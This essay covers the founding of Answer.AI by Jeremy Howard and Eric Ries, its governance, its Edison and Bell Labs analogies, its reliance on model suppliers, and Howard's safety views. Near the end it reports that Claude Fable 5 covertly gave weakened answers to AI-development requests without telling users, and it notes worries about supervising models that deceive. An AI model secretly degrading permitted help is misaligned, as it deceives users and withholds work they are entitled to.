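# The founding of Answer.AI by Jeremy Howard and Eric Ries

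## The launch, the founders, and who controls the company

Answer.AI is a small applied R&D lab that chooses its research questions based on the products it wants to make. Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist and teacher of machine learning, and Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, launched it on 12 December 2023 with 10 million US dollars from Decibel, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto. In *A new old kind of R&D lab*, Howard (2023) named himself founding chief executive and Ries founding director. He admitted that "we don't actually know what we're doing", but promised a fully remote team of generalists, chosen regardless of where they lived or had studied, who would turn research into products people could use. He modelled the lab on Thomas Edison's.

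Answer.AI set out to use existing foundation models and left the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to others. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on broad data and can be used to build many applications. Few organisations can afford to train one, so most developers adapt an existing model, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. Frontier labs train the most capable models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have worked towards AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better, though definitions vary.

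### The founders

Howard came to the venture from fast.ai, which he and Rachel Thomas had started in 2016. They expected deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to become one of the most important technologies in history, and feared that only a small group would understand and control it. So they gave away online courses, a software library that made the PyTorch toolkit easier to use, and research on training good models cheaply. More than six million people had watched the main course by October 2023, according to *The End of Finetuning*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Howard.

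Ries became known for the Lean Startup, a method for starting companies that treats a business plan as a set of guesses. Many founders used to treat the plan as a literal prediction, he told the podcast Software Engineering Daily in June 2026. Under his method, the founder states what customers will want, builds a "minimum viable product" (the simplest version that can test the guess), measures what happens and changes course if the guess was wrong. When Howard asked him about the new lab, Ries applied the same thinking to research. He said that people assume research comes first and development follows, which produces a lot of bad research, and that a lab with a product in view chooses better questions.

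Ries's other project was the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which requires its listed companies to work towards long-term value. Howard also wanted Ries for this long-term focus. He wrote that harnessing AI would take years, and that few companies can keep to a plan for that long unless their governance protects it.

### From free courses to paid products

Howard said Answer.AI had the same mission as fast.ai, which was to make AI more accessible. Fast.ai had given everything away, but Answer.AI would sell products and services, use the income to take on larger projects, and reduce costs over time. He especially wanted to reach customers whom existing approaches could not serve.

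In *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, Howard (2024) explained why teaching was no longer enough. In 2016, anyone who wanted to use deep learning had to train a model, so teaching people to train models gave them access. By 2024, they could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini without that knowledge, much as iPhone owners use the internet without knowing its protocols. But someone could now make an app with AI in fifteen minutes and then get stuck on the first change or repair, because they did not understand what they had made.

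In that post, on 7 November 2024, Howard announced that fast.ai was joining Answer.AI. He also opened a course in programming with AI, built around the lab's Solveit software, and it sold out within 24 hours. Fast.ai had released no new course for more than two years, so the merger brought teaching back, this time as a paid product. Because a course with limited places reaches fewer people than free videos do, the new method widens access only if the products themselves spread.

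### The ULMFiT claim

Howard's strongest scientific credential at the launch was ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), which he called the basis of all popular language models, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. If he is right, ULMFiT is good evidence for his larger bet that a few people with modest means can do research that the biggest labs come to depend on.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, were working on a narrower problem: sorting texts into categories, for instance film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Researchers then mostly trained a new model for each such task, which took many labelled examples. ULMFiT gets by with far fewer, in three steps:

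1. Train a language model, which learns to predict the next word, on general text. Howard and Ruder used 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. Go on training it to predict the next word, now on texts from the task itself, such as film reviews. The learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the model, differs by layer: each layer gets the rate of the layer above it divided by 2.6, so the lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, change least. All the rates climb over roughly the first tenth of training and then slowly fall.
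3. Add new layers that output a category and train on the labelled examples. The old layers start frozen, and the researcher releases them one at a time from the top, so that the model does not lose what it learned in the earlier steps.

ULMFiT had lower error than the best earlier systems on all six test datasets, though the difference on the smallest was not statistically significant. It reduced error by 22% on IMDb film reviews, 23.7% on news topics and 18.2% on Yelp reviews sorted into two classes, but by only 4.8% and 2.0% on two of the others. The abstract claims a reduction of 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but the paper's figures show this on only three of the six. ULMFiT's result with few labels is more impressive. Given 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a model trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels.

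But the central idea was more than two years older than ULMFiT. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) at Google trained a language model on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents. Their language-model version misclassified 7.64% of IMDb reviews, against 4.6% for ULMFiT. Howard and Ruder credited them with first proposing the approach. Howard, posting as jph00 on Hacker News in October 2025, also acknowledged the precedent, but argued that Dai and Le had missed the key insight of starting with a large general-purpose corpus.

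His own paper supports him mainly where data is scarce. When Howard and Ruder left out the first step, the error on a set of about 5,500 questions nearly doubled, from 5.69% to 10.67%. On 25,000 labelled film reviews it rose only from 5.00% to 5.63%, and on 120,000 news items it hardly changed.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* connects Howard and Ruder's work to ChatGPT. In this 2018 paper, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first GPT model and named the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. But they replaced the LSTM, the type of network both earlier pairs had used, with a Transformer, which handles long passages better. They also trained in two stages, with no separate round of next-word prediction on the task's own texts, although they found it helpful to keep next-word prediction as a secondary goal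 during fine-tuning.

Howard argued in reply to a forum user called Al-Khwarizmi that ULMFiT's full three-step approach returned with GPT-3.5 Instruct, which formed the basis of the first ChatGPT. ULMFiT and GPT-3.5 Instruct both move from general to specialised data, but the resemblance is loose because ULMFiT's last step trains a model to choose among fixed categories, while a chatbot has to write text. ULMFiT is one of the direct ancestors of today's language models, but calling it "the basis of all" of them overstates its role.

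When Howard advertised the three-step approach, he had already called it wrong in the Latent Space interview two months before the launch. He argued that developers should include every kind of data from the start and gradually shift the mixture towards the tasks they care about.

### Money and votes

Howard set up Answer.AI as a for-profit company focused on long-term impact. He wrote that Ries had helped him use this structure to ensure the company would "always reflect my vision and strategy", but he did not mention voting rights. Howard later commissioned an assessment from Eric Gilliam, a historian of research laboratories, and published it in January 2024 as *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs*. In it, Gilliam wrote that the founders had kept enough voting shares to prevent investors from vetoing their decisions. He also relayed Howard's assurance that the investors understood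 they were primarily backing a lab. Gilliam saw no pressure on the company to reach the revenue that venture capitalists often expect of a software company within its first year or two.

Howard also wanted to keep the staff "ruthlessly small." He had grown Fastmail, an email service, to a million accounts with three full-time employees. A small staff helps the founders keep control, because a company with a low payroll needs to raise money less often and so has fewer occasions to give investors votes in exchange for it.

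Answer.AI raised another 8 million dollars in 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Google AI leads among latest investors in Australian AI pioneer's new startup*. The round came from angel investors, who invest their own money. They included Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who jointly led Google's work on Gemini; Meta's head of product management for generative AI; and founders of the AI companies Hugging Face, Cohere and Together AI. So some of the people who make foundation models invested in a lab that planned to build on such models. The two rounds total 18 million dollars, and Answer.AI appears to have announced no other since. Gilliam's statement about the votes applies only to the first round.

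The company now describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a term Howard did not use at the launch. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. The charter lets directors turn down a profitable course that would harm the stated purpose. But shareholders elect the directors, so the founders' votes still matter. Investors with a majority of the votes could replace the directors with people who would weigh those interests differently.

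### Whether profit and public benefit align

Howard defended the for-profit form by arguing that, given enough time, "maximizing shareholder value and maximizing societal benefits are entirely aligned". Later in the same post he made the weaker claim that making a profit and doing good "can be" entirely aligned. The difference matters because if the two always align in the long run, patient investors are all the protection a company needs, and special voting arrangements are unnecessary.

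Ries has since published a book, *Incorruptible*, which supports only the modest version. In an excerpt, *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, Ries (2026) describes a founder who made billions for his investors and spent years under pressure to attend to the share price, but lost his job anyway. Ries criticizes himself for teaching people to build something worth protecting, "but not how to protect it".

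Ries gave Software Engineering Daily the example of Twilio, a communications software company. Its founder held shares with extra votes, which expired seven years after the company went public, and 199 days later he was out as chief executive. Twilio's revenue had kept growing, but its share price had fallen by 80 or 90% by Ries's recollection, so the investors had at least an arguable case for replacing him. Ries also cited a Harvard Law School study of venture-backed companies, which found that under standard governance only 20% of founders are still chief executive three years after going public. That figure measures how often founders lose their posts, but not whether their companies then treat the public any worse.

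His point about externalities, the harms and benefits to outsiders, is harder to reconcile with Howard's stronger claim. If a firm's pollution makes people ill, their illness does not appear in its accounts, even in the long run, unless a court, a regulator or angry customers step in.

Ries believes that decent conduct is often profitable. His favourite example is the internet company Cloudflare, which began giving away web encryption even though it was the main reason customers moved to a paid plan. Fewer customers upgraded, as the board had expected, but sign-ups then rose about tenfold. For a while, though, the decision looked like a loss, and a company whose investors can overrule it may never be able to keep such a policy long enough to benefit.

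His remedy is to write the purpose into the charter, run the company by it, and build a structure that stops directors or investors from overriding it. Answer.AI has the public benefit status he recommends and, by Gilliam's account, founders whom investors cannot outvote. Ries thinks founder control is better than standard governance but not "the best way to go". One reason for doubt is that founders' votes keep outsiders from taking over but do little about decline from within. Google's founders hold special voting shares, yet Ries said in Mixergy's *Eric Ries*, another podcast interview from 2026, that he had found a recurring complaint of creeping mediocrity in blog posts by long-serving employees who had left.

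Ries prefers the arrangement at Anthropic, whose founders he advised after they left OpenAI. They planned to protect their commitment to AI safety by taking money only from investors who shared it. Ries asked what would happen if they misjudged one. An early backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed sympathetic. After it collapsed, its Anthropic shares went on sale to buyers who did not share the founders' commitment. Anthropic's safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint directors to the company's board. Ries says he played only "a bit part" in all this.

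Howard's assurance that his investors understand what they have backed may not apply to later shareholders, since shares can change hands, as the FTX episode shows. The founders' votes protect against that risk as long as Howard and Ries hold them and agree with each other. In his launch post, Howard mentions no trust or other body that would protect the mission after them. But a private company that has raised $18 million has little to attract a raider, and the pressures Ries describes have mostly fallen on firms worth billions.

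## The Edison, General Electric and Bell Labs model

Howard took his plan for the lab from the early history of electricity. In 1831 Michael Faraday showed how to harness a new source of power, but nobody yet knew which products it would make possible. In 1876 Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, to work that out, and his company later became part of General Electric. Howard thought AI was at the same point by 2023. He asked where all the "AI-powered products and services" were that make life and work dramatically easier. Answer.AI would do the research and development to produce them. He did not claim to know what it would find, and quoted Faraday's doubt about his own discovery: "it may be a weed instead of a fish".

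Electricity was further along by 1876 than this version suggests. Edison paid for the laboratory mostly with royalties from the stock ticker and other telegraph inventions, as Paul Israel, managing editor of the Edison Papers at Rutgers University, said in PBS's *Interview with Paul Israel*. Inventors had been producing light by heating materials with electricity for about eighty years, and arc lamps, which make a continuous bright spark between two electrodes, lit some public squares. *Thomas Edison, tinkerer* (2023), an essay by Gilliam in Works in Progress, says that nobody had an electric light cheap and durable enough for homes, and that many scientists doubted anyone ever would. So Edison is a better precedent for making a known technology affordable than for finding the first uses of a new one. That still suits Answer.AI, whose mission is to make AI more accessible.

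Gilliam did not object to the comparison, although he wrote in January 2024 that AI had not come close to matching electricity as a breakthrough. Howard has since also used the comparison to argue that governments should ensure everyone has some access to AI. In the *Pytorch Con Fireside Chat with Jeremy Howard and Anna Tong* (2025), he said that China had at first given electricity only to an elite, while America ran it down every road in New York.

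Howard's launch post mentions Edison and General Electric but not Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Gilliam compared Answer.AI to Bell Labs in his assessment, and later interviewers adopted the comparison. Redpoint, a venture capital firm, put "Building the Bell Labs of AI" in the title of the founders' episode of its podcast, Unsupervised Learning. Gilliam wrote his assessment at Howard's request, using the founders' written plans and several long conversations with Howard, though Answer.AI's home page, *Practical AI R&D*, calls it an "independent analysis". His description of Answer.AI comes largely from the founders, but he drew on his own earlier research for the history of the old laboratories.

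### Menlo Park and the electric light

Edison's work on the light bulb illustrates Ries's point that a product goal leads to better research. Edison had to make a lamp that lasted, which rivals had failed to do, but he also had to wire up a city, and thick copper wires would have cost too much. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current it carries. A lamp with four times the resistance needs only half the current for the same power, so a given wire loses a quarter as much. The cost of wiring, a development problem, therefore led Edison to look for a high-resistance filament (the thin strip that glows inside a bulb). Israel considers this his key insight.

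Besides the bulb, the system needed a more efficient generator, underground wiring, switches, meters and a power station. Gilliam counts over a hundred technical problems, which Edison solved in about two years. The business was profitable by the end of its sixth year.

Edison began with platinum filaments, which cost too much and were hard to manufacture. In 1879 a carbon filament burned for more than 13 hours. He and his assistant Charles Batchelor then rejected more than six thousand plant samples before settling on bamboo. Meanwhile his mechanic John Kruesi built a one-third-scale model of the planned Manhattan network on the laboratory grounds. Two weeks of rain ruined the first buried lines, so Kruesi and a young researcher tried one coating after another until a mixture of asphalt, linseed oil, paraffin and beeswax kept the water out.

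Historians disagree about how much of this Edison planned. According to *History and Invention*, the introduction to a study of the electric light based on the laboratory's records, he began with "overconfidence and a few half-baked ideas" and learned from his failures. It rejects both the popular image of men blindly testing thousands of materials and the idea that Edison was a modern research manager with a strategy. A product goal helped him ask better questions but did not give him a reliable plan.

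Howard's method is quite different from Edison's lighting project. He wants to solve small, easy problems first and build a "ladder" on which every rung is useful in itself, whereas Edison's bulb was of little use to a household until the generator and wires were ready. Edison's telephone work is a closer match. He invented a carbon transmitter that plugged into the existing telephone system and made voices much clearer. Answer.AI similarly wants to improve on what other companies' foundation models can do without rebuilding the models.

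Gilliam considered Menlo Park's dependence on Edison a serious weakness. Edison hired workers, many without scientific training, to carry out his own ideas, and the laboratory's resources shifted with his attention from one subject to the next. Gilliam thought the laboratory would probably have stopped functioning without him. Howard hires people who start their own projects, so Answer.AI should depend less on his ideas from day to day, but it does depend on his contacts for hiring. In *AI Magic*, a 2024 Latent Space interview, he said that nearly everyone who had entered the hiring process was someone he already knew well, often through fast.ai.

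### A long leash and a narrow fence

General Electric's research laboratory depended much less on one inventor, but Edison had almost nothing to do with it. Howard was right that Edison's organisation became General Electric, which was formed in 1892 when Edison's electric company merged with a rival, Thomson-Houston. The laboratory began separately in December 1900, in a barn behind the house of Charles Steinmetz, the firm's chief consulting engineer. Steinmetz installed Willis Whitney, a chemistry instructor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as its first director, according to Physics Today (1984).

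Researchers at Menlo Park spent years on one system, while Whitney's researchers worked on many separate projects to improve products that General Electric already sold. William Coolidge, who joined in 1905, looked for a way to make a bulb filament from tungsten, a metal too brittle to draw into wire. Working mainly by experiment, he eventually found a combination of metalworking steps and temperatures that produced wire a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Bulbs made with it lasted up to 27 times as long, and within five years 85% of all lamps used tungsten.

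Irving Langmuir was a more academic scientist who cared little about light bulbs. On his first day, Whitney told him to walk around the applied side of the laboratory and ask people about their work. He could spend a long time studying anything he liked, provided it bore directly on a problem they faced. Gilliam calls this rule a "long leash within a narrow fence".

Langmuir chose to study the black film that formed inside bulbs. Engineers blamed gas left behind by an imperfect vacuum, so he introduced gases one at a time to see what each did. After three years he had shown that the film was instead tungsten, which evaporated from the hot filament and settled on the glass. Nitrogen cut the evaporation a hundredfold but also cooled the filament and wasted power. He recovered the loss with a thicker, coiled filament, and the resulting bulb used half as much power per unit of light as Coolidge's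 and lasted three times as long as any other. The way tungsten vapour condensed also contradicted existing theory, and Langmuir's work on that discrepancy helped found surface chemistry and won him a Nobel Prize.

Bell Labs gave its researchers similar freedom, but employed systems engineers to find the problems most worth their time. A systems engineer knew the science, the factories, the telephone network's costs and the researchers. Gilliam thinks researchers can easily find good problems on their own but often miss the best ones, which may be worth ten times as much money or be twice as likely to work out. He advised Answer.AI to give someone this job, ideally full time.

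Howard adopted the model's freedom for researchers more fully than its limits on their work. He told Latent Space that the lab had no managers or compulsory meetings, and that he could not tell anyone what to work on. One researcher, Ben Clavié, decided the world needed a successor to BERT, an ageing language model still widely used for sorting and searching text. He recruited outside experts without asking permission, and Howard found out when a new channel appeared on the company's chat server.

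Howard credited this way of working to Gilliam, though he remembered the phrase as "a large yard with narrow fences". His version suits Answer.AI, because its limits on research are looser than Whitney's were. Whitney worked on specific faults in General Electric's products. Answer.AI's staff are guided by shared opinions that AI costs too much and is too complicated, and that researchers build too many new foundation models when they should adapt existing ones. Clavié could justify BERT's successor on those grounds, but they would also justify many less useful projects.

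General Electric and Bell could confine research to a narrow range of problems because they had large product lines. Their factories and customers supplied problems, and even a small improvement could repay years of research once the company applied it to millions of bulbs or telephones. Gilliam acknowledged that Answer.AI lacks Bell's scale, but still thought it could learn from Bell's systems engineers. The lab has a modest substitute for those engineers' view of the market. According to TubeGraph's machine-written summary of the Redpoint interview, every employee gets $500 a month to spend on AI products, and the staff then discuss the products' strengths and weaknesses. This could help the lab learn what other companies' products do badly, but not much about what people outside the lab would pay for.

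### Very small teams

Gilliam's best precedent for a lab without a large parent company is Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm founded by MIT acoustics professors. Only eight of its people were primarily responsible for getting the early ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, to work. Their leader, Frank Heart, kept the group small so everyone could understand the whole project. The software people knew something about hardware, and the hardware people could all program.

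Howard makes much the same case for generalists, arguing that large teams of specialists create friction, while one person with a firm grasp of the basics can now use AI to work in unfamiliar programming languages and tools. He had also seen a staff of three succeed at Fastmail. In 2024 he wanted to create "thousands of commercially successful products" with about 12 people. *Jeremy Howard on Building 5,000 AI Products with 14 People*, a May 2025 episode of The MAD Podcast, gives later figures in its title.

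That is more than 350 products per person. BBN's eight built one network and Fastmail's three ran one service, so neither shows that a small team can maintain thousands of products. Each product would need repairs, security updates and user support. Howard said that to write and maintain its software, the lab would need tools "quite a few orders of magnitude more efficient" than any that existed. His plan therefore depends on a technical advance for which the historical laboratories offer no precedent.

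Edison's Menlo Park lab had about a dozen people when he began work on the electric light, roughly the size Howard wanted for Answer.AI. By 1880, as the work moved from research into development, the staff had grown to 50 or 60, divided into several groups. Answer.AI may be able to avoid that growth because software doesn't require digging trenches or building bulb factories. But Edison needed most of his people for development, the half of the work that Howard says others neglect.

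AI could make up some of the difference, and Howard's hopes for small teams rest partly on it. But in a March 2026 interview, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, he cited a study by his own team and said AI had produced only a "tiny uptick" in what people were actually shipping. He blames the usual way of working with AI, in which people accept large amounts of code they do not understand, and thinks his lab has a better way. If he is right, Answer.AI's staff should be able to produce more than other programmers who have the same models.

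### Paying for the research

Edison's lighting research cost about 130,000 dollars over two and a half years, or 3.8 million in today's money. A group of financiers associated with the bank that became JP Morgan paid for it in return for a majority of the shares. Edison managed them partly by withholding information. Before he had a bulb his factory could make, he promised that the factory would open. He also kept his mechanic, Kruesi, away from investors because Kruesi could not grasp the difference between truth and what Edison called "deferred truth". Howard started with more than twice as much money and, by Gilliam's account, enough votes to overrule his investors, so he has less reason to hide bad news from them.

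Gilliam uses Thinking Machines as a warning about investors. Danny Hillis founded the company to build the parallel computer he had designed as a student at MIT, which split a calculation among many processors that worked at once. He recruited excellent researchers, and they met many of their technical goals. But he had raised money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from private investors. DARPA and Hillis wanted the most ambitious machine possible. The private investors needed profits, and the best customers were businesses such as banks and retailers, whose problems interested his staff much less. The company also spent far too much, notably on a long-term lease, and went bankrupt.

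Gilliam thinks Thinking Machines would eventually have faced the conflict even if it had spent more carefully. Howard is in a better position, since his investors know they are backing a lab and he wants to make commercial products anyway. But he cannot use his votes to make them invest again, and he will need them to if the lab spends its money before its products sell.

Gilliam says companies closed the old laboratories for financial and managerial reasons, not scientific ones. The recession of the 1970s squeezed research budgets, and in the 1980s managers focused more on short-term results. A court case broke up the Bell system, even though its veteran researchers still believed in their way of working. Universities could not easily adopt the model. The physicist Karl Compton, who admired General Electric's laboratory, tried to organise departments along similar lines when he became president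 of MIT, but existing interests were too strong. A new company has no departments to reorganise and, with the right investors, no pressure from shareholders for quick returns.

This is a good defence of how the laboratories did research, but it doesn't address their dependence on a rich parent company. Light bulb sales paid for Langmuir's three years of experiments, and telephone customers paid for research at Bell Labs. BBN didn't need such a parent because its money came mainly from research contracts, including one from DARPA to build the ARPAnet. Answer.AI has to find its own problems and fund itself from products that it must first invent. It may just need more time, since Edison's lighting business took about six years to become profitable and Answer.AI is not yet three years old.

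## How the lab set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic

Answer.AI can stay small partly because it leaves the most expensive work to other companies. In his launch post, Howard wrote that the lab was "not working on building AGI" and wanted to make good use of existing models. It would research how fine-tuning could make smaller models practical, and what keeps people from using AI more widely. Some of these problems might be "too small for the big labs to care about", but he thought together they mattered a great deal.

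Howard said OpenAI and Anthropic had done "an astonishing job", and he cited an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". If that was right, a lab could leave AGI to others and lose little, because the remaining work was finding uses for it. But Howard attributed the claim to experts in the field and did not endorse it. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* he said that when his research took a model beyond its training data, it went from "incredibly clever" to "worse than stupid", and that he saw this several times a day. He was talking about the models of early 2026, which stronger ones have since replaced. His plan works whether or not AGI has arrived, as long as existing models are good enough to build on.

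### Whether anyone was neglecting applications

Howard also believed that the search for useful applications was getting too little attention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agreed. He wrote in *Import AI 353*, a December 2023 issue of his newsletter, that "no one has figured out the right interface to AI". He used text, voice and image interfaces and found none particularly satisfying, because they applied old designs to a new technology. He was interested to see what Answer.AI would change.

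The premise is much weaker three years later. In September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things for their users. It opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. Anthropic sells a programming tool, Claude Code, alongside its chatbot. These companies put far more money into applications than Answer.AI has ever raised.

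Howard can still argue that they are building the wrong ones. He said in the 2026 interview that developers judge a tool by whether it can complete a whole piece of work on its own, while he would judge it by whether the user ends up understanding the subject deeply. He also complained that Claude Code gives its model a text terminal much like the ones programmers had 40 years ago, which is close to what Clark had said about interfaces. Dots and Muse mostly do things on the user's behalf, so they don't meet Howard's test. But the gap in the market is now narrower than the one he described in 2023, and it is less obvious that customers will pay someone to fill it.

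### No moat

At the launch, Howard wrote, "There's no moat, and we don't even care!" A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. He wanted the lab to work on growing the market rather than its own share of it.

This makes sense for the mission, because AI becomes more accessible if a large company copies one of the lab's ideas and offers it to millions of people. But Answer.AI earns nothing from the copy, and it needs income to pay for its research. Choosing small problems doesn't protect it for long either, because a product that attracts many customers is no longer too small for the big labs.

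Tim Scarfe, who interviewed Howard in 2026, pointed out that people who develop a new technology with Claude send their work to Anthropic, which could copy it and compete with them. Howard did not address the copying. He replied that the privacy risk was real but perhaps not much greater than it had been with Google and Microsoft.

### Dependence on suppliers

A company that builds a product on Claude normally pays for each request its software sends to the model through an API (application programming interface), and the supplier sets the price and terms. When Rachel Thomas, Howard's co-founder at fast.ai, joined Answer.AI in 2026, she asked whether the major labs would block small companies from building on their work (*My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, Thomas, 2026). Her example was Anthropic's plan to charge more for using its software development kit (SDK), a set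 of tools for building on Claude, than for using its web app.

Anthropic had announced the plan in May. Its subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a limited amount of use, which covered both Anthropic's own apps and outside tools built on the SDK. From 15 June, the outside tools would instead draw on a separate credit of 20 to 200 dollars a month, charged at full API rates, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Anthropic's own apps would keep their old limits. Heavy use through outside tools had strained the company's flat-rate pricing, but the change would have made those tools more expensive to use than Anthropic's competing products. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, published an explanation the day after the announcement because many of its users were asking what the change meant.

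Anthropic had already paused the planned changes when Thomas wrote her post on 18 August. It did so on the day they were due to start, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), and SDK use still counts against the ordinary subscription limits. In October, Anthropic also added monthly API credits to several plans.

Her concern still holds despite the mistake, because Anthropic could bring the plan back and small companies were already at a disadvantage. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* rules, developers are to connect their products through the API and may not let customers log in with a Claude subscription. A start-up therefore has to pay API prices, while Anthropic can offer its own apps on subscriptions that The Decoder called heavily subsidized.

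A supplier can also limit what its model will help with. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected, including some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and the company apologised the next day.

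Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, so users now see when the system passes a request to an older model. The company explained that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Answer.AI does not build frontier models, but its work can resemble that of labs that do. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which the restriction covers infrastructure for training a model across many processors. In 2024 Answer.AI released software that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on two consumer graphics cards (*Practical AI R&D*, the lab's home page). An automatic filter might struggle to tell that kind of project from a frontier lab's.

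### Open-weight models as a way out

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines or pay a hosting company to run it. The developer cannot later raise the price of those copies or weaken them. Howard said on The MAD Podcast in May 2025 that open models such as China's DeepSeek and Qwen were outpacing closed ones, and that companies would really compete on efficiency and cost.

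Open models are now good enough for many products, though "outpacing" was too strong. The data science software company Posit (2026) began offering customers Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In internal tests, K3 felt somewhere between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and it cost the same as the cheaper Sonnet 5. Posit found K3 and another open model, GLM 5.2, a bit rougher than their closed equivalents, but both produced text almost twice as fast as Anthropic's models.

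Open weights can still come with conditions. Willison (2026) noted when K3 came out that Moonshot requires businesses above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement before using it commercially. Seven hosting companies were already offering the model, but most charged the same as Moonshot, so competition had not yet lowered the price. Nobody can take back a copy Answer.AI has downloaded, but that copy will fall behind newer models, so the lab would also depend on Moonshot, or a developer like it, to publish the next one.

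### Howard's view of safety

Howard also favours open models because he thinks the greatest danger from AI lies in who controls it. In the launch post's one paragraph on safety, he wrote that AI was becoming more capable, but that poor algorithmic decisions had been harming society for years. He said the lab would learn from that experience and align applications "with the needs of people today", and pointed to the data ethics course that fast.ai had created three years earlier.

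In May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied that the greatest risks in the history of technology had come from the people who controlled it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) developed the argument that July, in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for companies developing frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

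Howard argues that a foundation model, like a computer or a pen, has no fixed purpose, so its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The staff of a few companies would still have the full model and could fine-tune it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, so their lead would grow.

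Howard thought that if AI became enormously powerful, everyone who wanted power would try to join OpenAI or Anthropic, take them over or steal their models. Others would train their own, which he thought cost about $100 million. To stop them, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, because people can train a model by linking many machines over the internet.

Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. People who did harm with a model would be liable, and companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. He wanted the models to be available to everyone because he thought most people would use them to create and protect. He used the same reasoning in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

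Liability works well for a bad loan decision or a faulty medical device, where a court can find the person responsible and make them pay, but badly for a disaster that nobody could pay for. A developer also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Howard answered that defenders would have the same models and would outnumber attackers. That may be true in computer security, where a defender can fix a flaw once someone finds it, but it is less convincing for a new disease, which could spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

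Howard also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. That date is still far off, but Anthropic justified its limits on Fable 5 by saying that recent models could already speed up their own development. The forecast was a poor reason to wait even in 2023, because he wrote in the same essay that no data could settle how far AI would go.

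### Anthropic's case for frontier research

Anthropic, whose founders Ries had advised, published the opposite view in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), nine months before Answer.AI's launch. The essay accepts that present models can be biased, unreliable and dishonest, but warns that fixing those faults may not prepare anyone for the problems of later models. It argues that people may struggle to supervise a system more capable than they are, much as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves, especially if the system has learned to deceive them.

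Anthropic gave four reasons to do safety research on the largest models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by checking its answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

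The company admitted that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. But it feared that the most careful researchers would learn too little if they worked only on models far behind the frontier.

Howard accepted much of the labs' reasoning. He wrote in his 2023 essay that there was "no conflict" between their warnings and their building of frontier models, because they believed nobody could understand the risks without access to the best models. But he concluded that if safety research needs the best models, researchers everywhere should have them.

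The two sides also differ over how much can be learned from present experience. Anthropic described an optimistic scenario in which existing safety methods are largely sufficient and the main risks are misuse, job losses, shifts in international power and worse versions of today's faults. Answer.AI's approach to safety suits that scenario well. But Anthropic also said that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. If so, a good record with present applications is weak evidence that later models will be safe.

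Anthropic said much less about why anyone should trust it with frontier AI. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, Matuschak objected that it never discusses the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that founders, funders and employees would face, or how Anthropic's work would affect other labs.

### The argument in 2026

Later events have given both sides some support. Anthropic at first held back its Mythos class of models, which includes Fable 5, because they were so much better at finding flaws in software. Anthropic had predicted this kind of danger, which comes with general capability and appears first in the strongest models. But Moonshot published Kimi K3 less than two months after Fable 5 came out, and Posit rated Kimi K3 nearly as good for general work. Posit did not report on hacking ability, but the short gap supports Howard's point that other organisations will soon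 train comparable models.

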